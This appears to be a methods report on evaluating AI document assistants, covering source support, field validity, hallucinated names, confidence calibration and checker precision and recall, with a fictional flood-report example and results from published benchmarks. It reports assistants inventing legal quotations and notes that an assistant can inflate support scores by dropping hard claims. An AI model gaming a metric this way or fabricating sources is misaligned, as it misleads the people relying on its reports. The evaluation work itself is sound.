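# Testing AI assistants for source support, valid fields, hallucinated names and calibrated confidence

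## The assistants under test and the four kinds of fault

An AI document assistant is a program that turns one or more texts into new prose or a structured record. Lawyers ask such assistants about statutes, and libraries have tried them on catalogue records. Testers run an assistant on documents for which they already know the right answers and count the faults in its output. These faults fall into four groups: claims that the source does not support, field values that are malformed or wrong, names that refer to nothing real, and stated confidence that does not match how often the assistant is right.

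A writing assistant produces a report, a brief or a summary, usually with citations. A record-making assistant turns a document into a record, which is a set of named fields such as title, date and publisher. Some products do both.

Both kinds run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and writes by repeating such predictions. The prompt is the text the model receives, which contains the instructions and usually the material to work on. When there is too much material to include, a search step called retrieval picks out the passages that look relevant and adds only those to the prompt. A record-making assistant also follows a schema, the written definition of a record's fields, their types and their allowed values. In testing, a gold label is the answer that qualified people have agreed is correct. A judge is a program, usually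 another language model, that scores output when there is too much for people to read.

*Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (Arana-Catania and Jefferies, 2026) describes a test at the Bodleian Libraries in Oxford that used several of these parts. Five models processed page scans of 87 dissertations, mostly from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, under twelve versions of the prompt, and produced 5,220 records. Each prompt contained a task description, hints and a required output format. The correct answers came from the library's old card catalogue, with fuller modern records for 13 of the dissertations. GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, transcribed the cards, so if it misread a card, a correct record could be marked wrong.

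### A worked example

Suppose an assistant receives a 12-page progress report on a flood-defence project in the fictional town of Eastmere, and produces a one-page briefing and a catalogue record. The briefing makes 20 claims, each with a page citation. A claim is one statement that a reader can check by itself. The record has eight fields, each with a stated confidence. Everything is right except four entries.

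| Where | What the assistant wrote | What is the case | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Project costs rose 40% (page 7) | The figure on page 7 is 14% | Claim without source support |
| Record, date | 2025-02-30 | 28 February 2025 | Invalid field value |
| Briefing | Tomas Ellerwick was lead engineer | The name is nowhere in the report, and there is no such engineer | Hallucinated name |
| Record, publisher | Environment Agency, 95% confident | Eastmere Borough Council | High confidence in a wrong value |

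Similar faults occur in real outputs. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on automatically checking claims against sources, includes a test pair much like the cost figure. The claim is that a study had 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source has 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The gold label is "Not Attributable" because one wrong number is enough to make the claim unsupported, even though half of it matches.

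In tests at the Bodleian, GPT-4.1 made several kinds of error on a single item, the title page of a Leiden law dissertation of 1759. It received the same basic instructions each time, and only the output format changed. In one format it added a height of 22 cm, although the scans no longer included the ruler that showed the size. In another it gave the date as 1770, though it gave 1759 correctly in the other two. The record with the wrong date also linked a subject heading to a Library of Congress web address that does not exist, and linked Leiden University to the web address for a person. Arana-Catania and Jefferies chose this item because their tests processed it first, not because of its errors.

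One wrong publisher field marked 95% doesn't show that an assistant is overconfident, because a well-calibrated assistant will still get about one in twenty such answers wrong. Showing overconfidence takes many fields, with those marked 95% turning out right much less often than that.

### Why one test cannot stand in for another

Source support means that a text backs up a claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) counts a claim as supported by a passage P if an ordinary hearer who understands the claim in its context would affirm the sentence "According to P, [claim]." For example, "According to page 7, project costs rose 40%" fails this test if page 7 gives no such figure, even if costs did rise 40%. Factual accuracy depends on whether the claim is true, whatever the passage contains.

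A claim can have either of these properties without the other. Suppose the Eastmere briefing also includes the true claim that the town flooded in 1953. The model may well have learned this in training, but it isn't in the report, so the claim is accurate but unsupported. Now suppose the report misprints the length of a flood wall as 3.2 km instead of 2.3 km, and the briefing repeats the error. That claim is fully supported but false. A tester who checks only against the report will pass it, which may be appropriate if the assistant's job was to summarise, but the council still gets the wrong length.

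Checking names is different from both. If the briefing credits the wall's design to the council's finance director, a search will confirm that the director exists, but the claim is still wrong. Microsoft's *Define good output quality*, a guide to evaluating AI output, gives a similar example. Meeting notes record a discussion about delaying a launch, with no decision yet. The faulty output is a record with "Delay launch to next quarter" in the decision field and Alex as the owner of a follow-up task. There may be an Alex in the office, but nothing in the notes shows that Alex was given that task. Microsoft advises checking whether output reflects its source before asking whether it is useful, since the faulty version is more decisive than an accurate one and could easily score higher on usefulness.

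A field's value can be well-formed and permitted but still wrong. For example, the Environment Agency is a real body and its name is spelled correctly, but it did not publish the Eastmere report. Confidence is a separate issue, because a confidence of 30% in a correct publisher would be a poor guide for whoever decides which fields to review.

One sentence can also fail two tests. The Ellerwick sentence contains a hallucinated name and lacks source support, so it belongs in both counts. Adding the two counts would include it twice.

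### The trouble with "hallucination"

Researchers and companies often call all of this "hallucination", a word whose meaning has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage the source did not support, even a true one. As people began to use language models without a source document, it came to cover false statements about the world.

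Liu and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes to illustrate the confusion over what counts as a hallucination. A model receives a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might accept it as true. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state what it treats as the truth, how much of that the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

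Some papers divide hallucination into two kinds. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) separates closed-domain hallucination, where a model told to use only a given text adds information that isn't in it, from open-domain hallucination, where the model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to a particular text. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor by 29 percentage points on the closed kind and 19 on the open kind, a difference that a single figure would have hidden. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "faithfulness" and "factuality".

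The finer labels also have conflicting definitions. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a paper on Persian idioms and proverbs, defines a "factual hallucination" as content that cannot be inferred from the source but is correct about the world. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) defines it as content that conflicts with known facts about the world. The 1953 flood is a factual hallucination under one definition but not the other.

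Even answers that everyone agrees are false can contain different kinds of error, which need different checks. *FactNet* (2026) sorted the wrong answers that models gave to factual questions. About 34% confused one entity with another, often one with a similar name, 28% gave a wrong date, such as a death date for a birth date, and 24% misstated a number. Checking names against a list of real ones would miss most of the entity confusions, because both entities exist.

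### Units of scoring

A test item is one input and its gold labels, which are the answers that qualified people have settled on. Here the input is the Eastmere report. The unit of scoring is the thing being marked, which can be a document, a claim, a field or a name. The error rate is the number of faulty units divided by the number checked. If the briefing contains five names, the Eastmere output has four error rates, one for each type of unit.

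| Unit | Faulty | Checked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document (briefing and record) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Claim | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Field | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Name in the briefing | 1 | 5 | 20% |

Much of the gap between the fault rate per claim and the fault rate per document arises because a document contains many claims. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being faulty, a document of *n* claims has at least one fault with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10% for 5 claims, 33% for 20 and 64% for 50. Scoring by document therefore penalises long documents, and an assistant can improve its score by writing less.

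Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured the shares of faulty claims and faulty answers for eight legal assistants, counting a claim as faulty when the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. One assistant paired GPT-5 with BM25, a keyword search method. On 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers were faulty. Its answers averaged 17.9 claims, and half of the 30 faulty answers had exactly one faulty claim. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers of that length would contain at least one faulty claim. The real share is lower because faults cluster in some answers and because answer length varies a lot.

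Which assistant looks better can depend on whether faults are counted by claim or by answer. With the same search method and questions, GPT-4 had a slightly lower fault rate by claim than the open model Mixtral-8x7B (2.9% against 3.4%), but a much higher one by answer (30.9% against 20.1%). GPT-4's lead by claim also depends on how the rate is calculated. The published claim rates appear to be averages of each answer's own rate, which give a short answer as much weight as a long one. Das and colleagues also list how many answers had one faulty claim, how many had two, and so on. Pooling those counts gives about 63 faulty claims in 2,010 for GPT-4 (3.1%) and 43 in 1,505 for Mixtral (2.9%), which puts Mixtral slightly ahead by claim as well.

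Companies' error rates also depend on whether they count claims or responses. In 2025 OpenAI scored its models on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched off. Its o3 model got 12.7% of claims wrong and GPT-4o 12.9%, but o3 made at least one major error in 22.0% of responses and GPT-4o in 20.6%, so the ranking reverses here too, though the differences are small. For gpt-5-thinking the rates were 4.5% and 4.8%, closer than the arithmetic above would suggest, presumably because the response figure leaves out minor errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) again describes both units. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses with any error and how often the model repeats an error that a user had flagged. For both 2026 documents the company chose prompts likely to cause errors, which affects the rates just as the choice of unit does, and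 it warns that the rates do not describe ordinary use.

Small samples are also a problem when the unit scored is large, such as a whole response. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses from three assistants that answer from supplied documents. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT (6 of 15 responses) and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15), a difference of only four responses.

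An error rate averaged over all the fields in a set of records can hide which fields contain the errors. *Better Recommendations* (2025), a study of library cataloguing, notes that AI-generated records do well on basic fields such as title and author, but that subject headings still need a good deal of human oversight. A library that looked only at the average might review the wrong fields.

### Precision, recall and F1

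Besides measuring the assistant's error rate, testers need to measure how well the checker, either a judge or a human reviewer, finds those errors. They use precision and recall for this. Suppose five briefings contain 100 claims, and the gold labels mark 10 of them as unsupported. A checker flags 8 claims, and 6 of those are among the 10.

- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are faulty: 6/8, or 75%.
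- Recall is the share of faulty claims that the checker flagged: 6/10, or 60%.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 67%.

F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A checker with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average is 55%. Plain accuracy, the share of all 100 claims that the checker labels correctly, is much less useful here, because this checker scores 94% and one that never flagged anything would score 90%.

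All three measures depend on what the checker is supposed to find. The same checker passes 92 claims, including 88 of the 90 supported ones. If we score it on finding *supported* claims, its precision becomes 96% and its recall 98%, even though it still misses four of the ten bad claims.

*ExpertQA* (2023) compared an automatic support checker with human judgements and found that it identified supported claims with high precision but low recall. When the checker approved a claim, people usually agreed, but it failed to approve many claims that people had accepted. Anyone who used it to flag faults in the Eastmere briefing should therefore expect many false alarms.

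## Source support: does the cited text back the claim?

A claim has source support if it passes the "according to" test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin and colleagues, 2021). Two works from 2023 shaped how testers turn this test into a score. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues) breaks a long answer into atomic facts, which are statements small enough to check one at a time. ALCE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, has models write answers with citations and scores both the answers and the citations. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes checking atomic claims as the standard method for open-ended text. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the common preference for citing very short passages to ALCE.

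### From a finished text to a set of labels

Checking a document takes five steps, whether a person or a program does it.

1. Split the text into claims. "Work began in April 2023 and has cost 40% more than planned" contains two. If the date is right and the cost is wrong, the sentence fails as a whole, but one of its two claims passes.
2. Replace pronouns and other back-references. "It halted work for three weeks" becomes "The January storm halted work on the Eastmere flood wall for three weeks". Otherwise the checker doesn't know what to look for.
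3. Pair each claim with its citations. This is easy when a citation follows every claim, and harder when one citation stands at the end of a five-sentence paragraph.
4. Fetch the source and find the relevant passage.
5. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

Shortcuts at the fourth step cause errors. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE, a widely used checking program, reads only the snippets that a search engine shows under each result, which can leave out the table or footnote that settles the matter. Their own checker downloads the whole source, including PDFs, and passes the most relevant 1,500 words or so to a judge model. In one of their examples, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and it cited the SimpleQA paper. The reference is correct, but according to the paper, the answers to the questions should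 not change over time.

Many published scores merge "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into one failing grade. Separating them is useful because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim the source doesn't mention may be true and only need a better source.

### Scoring a ten-claim briefing

Suppose the Eastmere assistant writes a new briefing of ten claims, this time from several council documents. Eight of the claims have citations, 12 in all. A citation helps if the cited page backs at least part of the claim.

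| | Claim | Citations | Citations that help | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work began in April 2023 | 1 | 1 | Supported |
| 2 | The wall will be 2.3 km long | 1 | 1 | Supported |
| 3 | Contractors have finished 1.6 km of the wall | 2 | 2 | Supported |
| 4 | The council pays half the cost | 1 | 1 | Supported |
| 5 | A January storm halted work for three weeks | 2 | 1 | Supported |
| 6 | The new pumps passed their test and now run at night | 2 | 2 | Supported |
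| 7 | Costs rose 40% because of steel prices | 2 | 1 | Contradicted (the rise was 14%) |
| 8 | Residents back the design | 1 | 0 | Not mentioned |
| 9 | The wall will protect 900 homes | 0 | – | No citation |
| 10 | Work will finish in December | 0 | – | No citation |

These labels give three scores:

- Claim support is the share of all claims that their citations fully support: 6/10, or 60%.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that help: 9/12, or 75%.
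- Citation coverage is the share of claims that carry a citation: 8/10, or 80%.

The first score depends on whether claims without citations are counted. Fan and colleagues extract only claims that come with a reference, so their method would exclude claims 9 and 10 and give the briefing 6/8, or 75%. The briefing's citation precision is also 75%, so "75% citation accuracy" on a product page could refer to either measure.

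The names of the measures also vary between papers. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 198 questions from users of a cryptocurrency assistant. It reports "citation preciseness" of 87% to 97%, but this is the share of claims that carry a citation, which this report calls coverage. An assistant could score 100% by attaching the same irrelevant link to every sentence.

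### Raising the score by saying less

If the assistant deletes claims 7 to 10, every remaining claim is supported and the score rises from 60% to 100%. Citation precision also rises, to 8/9 (89%). But the council's briefing then leaves out the extra cost, the finish date and the number of homes protected.

One remedy is to list the points the briefing must cover before running the test, then count how many it covers with supported claims. Suppose the council wants to know about progress, funding, extra cost, finish date and homes protected. Both versions of the briefing give supported answers only on progress and funding, so both score 2/5, or 40%, for coverage. Deleting the hard claims therefore doesn't raise the score.

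Google uses a similar list in one part of its FACTS suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests: questions about images, factual questions from memory, questions with web search, and long answers based on a supplied document. For each image question, people write down the essential facts, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers most of them and contradicts nothing. A test for contradictions alone would have put GPT-5 clearly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, since it avoided them in 64.7% of answers against 57.3%. But Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often (68.4% against 59.9%). With both conditions applied, GPT-5 scored 44.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 46.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

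FACTS Grounding tests whether a document supports a model's response. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request, and an instruction to use only that document. Two judge models check whether every claim that needs support has it, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail the response. They also check whether the response meets the request, and a response that doesn't is counted as inaccurate however well supported it is. For example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this reply, but it doesn't answer the question. The rule works well against empty answers like this, but because the decision is yes or no, a full answer that omits one awkward figure may still pass.

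Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best FACTS Grounding score in December 2025, at 74.2%.

| Model | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

These are scores per response, so they look much worse than scores per claim would.

Gemini 3 Pro led the FACTS suite overall because of how well it answered from memory and with web search, but its predecessor did better when given a document. Someone choosing an assistant to summarise reports should therefore look only at the document score. In March 2026 Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview now led with web search (85.6%) and from memory (78.9%), but neither score measures performance with supplied documents.

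### Where the definition is hard to apply

Claim 7 in the Eastmere briefing is partly right, since steel prices did push up the cost. Some scoring rules give half a point for that, which would lift the briefing from 60% to 65%. The judge model in Wang and colleagues' study could award half a point, but the people who checked its work gave nothing for partial support, a rule the study takes from ALCE. Splitting claims more finely avoids most of these disputes. Here, "costs rose 40%" fails and "steel prices caused the rise" passes, so the briefing scores 7 out of 11.

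Claims that depend on arithmetic are harder to check. Suppose one council paper gives the original budget as £50 million and another gives the current forecast as £57 million. The briefing says that costs rose 14% and cites both. Neither paper contains that figure, but together they imply it, so the claim has source support. A checker that compares the claim with one paper at a time will wrongly mark it as unsupported. Testers can avoid this by giving the checker all of a claim's sources at once and having it redo the calculation.

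Such claims are common in analytical writing. Eswaran and colleagues sorted claims into exact ones, which the retrieved material states directly, derived ones, which follow from it by simple reasoning or addition, and fabricated ones, which have no basis in it. Derived claims made up 23% to 33% of the total, depending on the model, and fabricated ones 1% to 5%. The fabrication rate is low partly because a claim passes if anything the assistant retrieved supports it, even if the citation beside it points to the wrong page.

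Common knowledge needs its own rule. If the report says that work stopped from December to February and the briefing says it stopped over the winter, no sensible reviewer would ask for a source. FACTS Grounding lets claims pass if they don't require support. That exemption has to stay narrow, or it will cover everything the model happens to know. Everyone in Eastmere may know about the 1953 flood, but a reader elsewhere can't check it from the report. Writing down a few examples of claims that need a source and claims that don't, before scoring starts, helps reviewers apply the exemption consistently.

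An assistant can also report a discussion as a decision, as in Microsoft's example of the delayed launch. Nearly every word of "the team will delay the launch" appears in the meeting notes, so a checker that looks for shared words or a shared topic will approve it. The "according to" test works better because the notes support only the claim that the team discussed a delay. It also works better when an assistant changes "may" to "will".

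#### A real case with an invented quotation

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how an unsupported claim can survive a correction. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' side filed a brief that a lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day. According to the judge (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

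One of those cases was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that people who manage a company on behalf of others nearly always share its financial interests. Will found no such principle in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. The plaintiffs' lawyer had written to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", but the second claim was false for *Perconti*. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the law firm.

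An assistant that quotes a court case to support a legal principle claims both that the court wrote those words and that the decision supports the principle. A text search can settle the first claim, but someone has to read the decision to check the second. Removing the quotation marks withdraws only the claim about the wording. A test suite for a legal assistant should therefore score the two claims separately and include real cases with false descriptions as well as cases that don't exist.

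### Good links, relevant pages and unsupported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often citations that look sound fail to support the text. They tested 14 models as deep research agents, which are programs that search the web repeatedly and then write a cited report. The 130 questions came from two public benchmarks. Each citation went through three checks:

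- Link works: the address returns a readable page. Dead links, blocked pages and timeouts all fail.
- Relevant: a judge model decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim.
- Facts supported: a judge model compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand to calibrate it.

| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
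|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
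| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94% of the time and pages were relevant at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the cited facts only 39% to 77% of the time. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 link checks failed, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the facts beside them. Readers will therefore learn almost nothing about whether a report is sound by checking that a few links open.

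Onweller and colleagues also suggest that models that give more citations are less accurate, and contrast OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. The evidence for this is weak, because Anthropic's advantage comes from two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other three Claude models score between 52% and 59%, much like GPT-5.2 and Codex.

The sample may also be smaller than it looks. Every percentage in the second column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which would fit 30 questions per model, and some, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions. If there were only 30 questions per model, Pixtral Large's scores come from just five reports.

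#### More searching, less support

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is one request to a search engine or other outside program. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, while scores for factual support fell.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
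| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22, an average of 42. This average appears in the paper as a drop of "42%", but it is a difference in percentage points. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 fell by 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 by 28%.

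Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model more easily mixes up which fact came from which page as it reads more pages. That is plausible, but several features of the scoring could also explain some of the decline.

When a citation appears at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences of general explanation and then a fourth with a statistic and its source. The citation is in the right place, but the program tests all four sentences against that source, and the paragraph may score 25% because the source supports only the last one. If a model that searches more also writes longer passages between citations, its score will fall even if it handles sources just as well. The paper doesn't report how long the passages were.

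The program also checks each claim against only one source at a time, so a claim that combines information from two pages, like the 14% cost rise, can fail against both. Agents that read more pages probably write more such claims.

The fact check marks each claim as a pass or a fail. A claim fails if the source contradicts it, if the source doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that the other 52% of claims are false. Onweller and colleagues call the measure "factual accuracy", but it measures source support.

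The relevance check is weak in a different way because the judge sees only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words. That is usually enough to identify the topic, but in a long document the passage behind the claim may come much later. The paper mentions no such limit for the fact check. If there was one, some claims would have failed only because their evidence came after the cutoff.

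The counts for the second experiment are also missing and may be small. With only two tool calls, Claude's 80.0% could be four citations out of five, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be eleven out of fourteen. The steady decline over seven steps is harder to attribute to chance than any single figure, at least for Claude. A team with its own agent could follow up by running it at two or three search limits and having people check the same number of claims from each, comparing each claim with all of its cited sources.

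### Follow-up questions and repeated errors

HalluHard also finds a gap between good references and unsupported content, using a different method. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks natural follow-up questions, so every conversation has three turns. The tested models must cite sources for their factual claims. For law, research papers and medical guidelines, the checker tests whether the reference is right and whether its content backs the claim.

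On the research questions, web search got rid of most of the bad references but far fewer of the unsupported claims.

| Model, research questions | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

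The models failed partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which they couldn't open from the links they found. They could learn from a search result that a paper existed and what it was about, but they couldn't check the details. An assistant that receives its documents directly doesn't have this problem, so its failure rate could be much lower.

With search, the error rate averaged over all four subjects was 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. This average combines faulty responses in programming with faulty claims in the other subjects. Without programming, the rate is about 31% for Claude and 46% for GPT-5.2. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a higher rate with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

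In the subjects that require citations, the models did worse in later turns. Fan and colleagues think this is because a model reads the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier mistakes, and builds on them. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. In programming, the error rate fell in later turns because the requests tended to narrow from "build this" to "fix this function".

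Most tests of document assistants have only one turn, but people who use these assistants rarely stop at the first draft. A tester can add two follow-up requests to each item, which is still a short conversation, then score each turn separately and count how many errors repeat earlier ones.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, and users can often choose how much they reason. The evidence on whether this reasoning improves source support is mixed, and the tests that seem to disagree measure different tasks.

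Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning setting on legal questions, without web search. GPT-5.2's share of faulty claims was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's was 46.2% at low, 44.7% at medium and 44.8% at high. Turning reasoning on helped GPT-5.2 a lot, but adding more did little for either model. Across the whole benchmark, DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions had nearly the same rate (76.8% and 75.8%).

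The number of errors can grow even when the error rate stays flat, because models that reason more tend to write more. The checker took at most five claims from each response, which gave it 1,184 claims to check for Claude at the low setting and 1,454 at the high setting. Claude's error rate was nearly flat, so the number of faulty claims in the sample rises from about 547 to about 651. For GPT-5.2, the number falls from about 588 with no reasoning to about 380 at the high setting, even though it also made more claims.

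Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, publishes a leaderboard that seems to favour models that reason less. It relaunched the leaderboard soon after Gemini 3 Pro came out, with over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Each model must summarise every article using only what the article contains. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

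Vectara leaves refusals out of this rate and reports them separately, as an answer rate. Its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time, which stops a model from topping the chart by declining difficult articles. But the method doesn't penalise bland summaries. A model that copies three safe sentences from the article will score very well, and a small model may be more likely to do this. Vectara's prompt also forbids any inference, so a summary that draws a correct conclusion from two paragraphs breaks the rules. Because Vectara supplies both the detector and the ranking, a buyer would want the result confirmed with another checker.

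The leaderboard compares different models, which differ in much more than how much they reason. Results for reasoning models are more mixed on FACTS Grounding, which also penalises answers that don't meet the request. The reasoning model o3 scored 36.2%, below GPT-4.1's 45.6%, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reason, were near the top. Only a comparison of one model at several reasoning settings can isolate the effect of reasoning. This comparison costs little to run on an assistant's own documents, and the results should include the number of claims as well as the share that fail.

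### Are finer citations better?

A citation can point to a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Wang and colleagues found that paragraphs usually worked best for the model, though shorter citations seem better for the reader, who has less text to search.

The study gave four open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, a complete document cut into numbered chunks. The models answered 585 questions and cited chunks by number. The text stayed the same, but the chunks contained 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. A judge model then scored each statement for citation precision and for whether all the cited chunks together supported it. The study combines these scores into an F1 score, the measure described in the previous section.

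In one example, a model correctly answers a question about a man called Alberic III. When the source is split into one-sentence chunks, the model cites the sentence that names him but not the nearby sentences needed to establish the relationship. With paragraph chunks, a single citation covers the whole passage and supports the claim.

The best results usually came from chunks of four to eight sentences. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Among statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.37 with one-sentence chunks and 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks. Answer correctness barely changed with chunk size, so the better citations did not come at the expense of the answers.

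The size of the paragraph's advantage over the sentence is uncertain because a chunk counts as correct if any part of it is relevant, which favors large chunks. Wang and colleagues reply that the other half of the score doesn't have this bias, and that it fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of 16 comparisons. That shows that chunks can be too big, but not how much of the paragraph's lead comes from the bias.

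Matching by amount of text also has a weakness. With eight-sentence chunks, a statement that cites 8 to 15 sentences must cite exactly one chunk, since two would make 16. With one-sentence chunks, the same group contains statements for which the model picked out about ten separate sentences. Those statements are probably harder because their evidence is scattered around the document, so some of the difference may be due to their difficulty rather than to chunk size.

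Chunk size can also change which model scores higher. With two-sentence chunks, in the group citing 16 to 31 sentences, the smallest model scored 0.54, while the 70-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter models each scored about 0.39. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models outscored the smallest. Comparisons of assistants should therefore keep citation size constant, or at least report it.

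The best chunk size also depends on the task. With that Llama model and the same group of statements, four-sentence chunks worked best for questions that link two separate facts, and sixteen-sentence chunks worked best for summaries of government reports. Wang and colleagues picked a size for each type of task using half of the questions and tested it on the other half, where F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with one-sentence chunks.

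None of this measures how quickly or accurately people can check the citations, although the citations were made short for that purpose. Wang and colleagues report only their impression from labelling 200 statements themselves. When chunks were one or two sentences long, they often had to read beyond the citation to judge the claim. When chunks had sixteen or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

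## Automatic judges: how to tell whether the checker is right

Most of the support scores in the previous section came from automatic judges, which are programs that check claims. If a judge misses bad claims or flags good ones, its error rates are wrong, and the ranking of the assistants may be wrong too. A judge therefore needs to be tested before anyone relies on its counts.

### Three kinds of checker

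An entailment model is a language model trained to take a short passage and a claim and estimate the probabilities that the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024), Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues tested several checkers on legal answers. One checker scored every sentence of an answer against every sentence of the sources, kept the best match and applied a cut-off. This method works when a single source sentence supports the claim, but it fails on claims like the 14% cost rise in Eastmere, which follows from two council papers read together.

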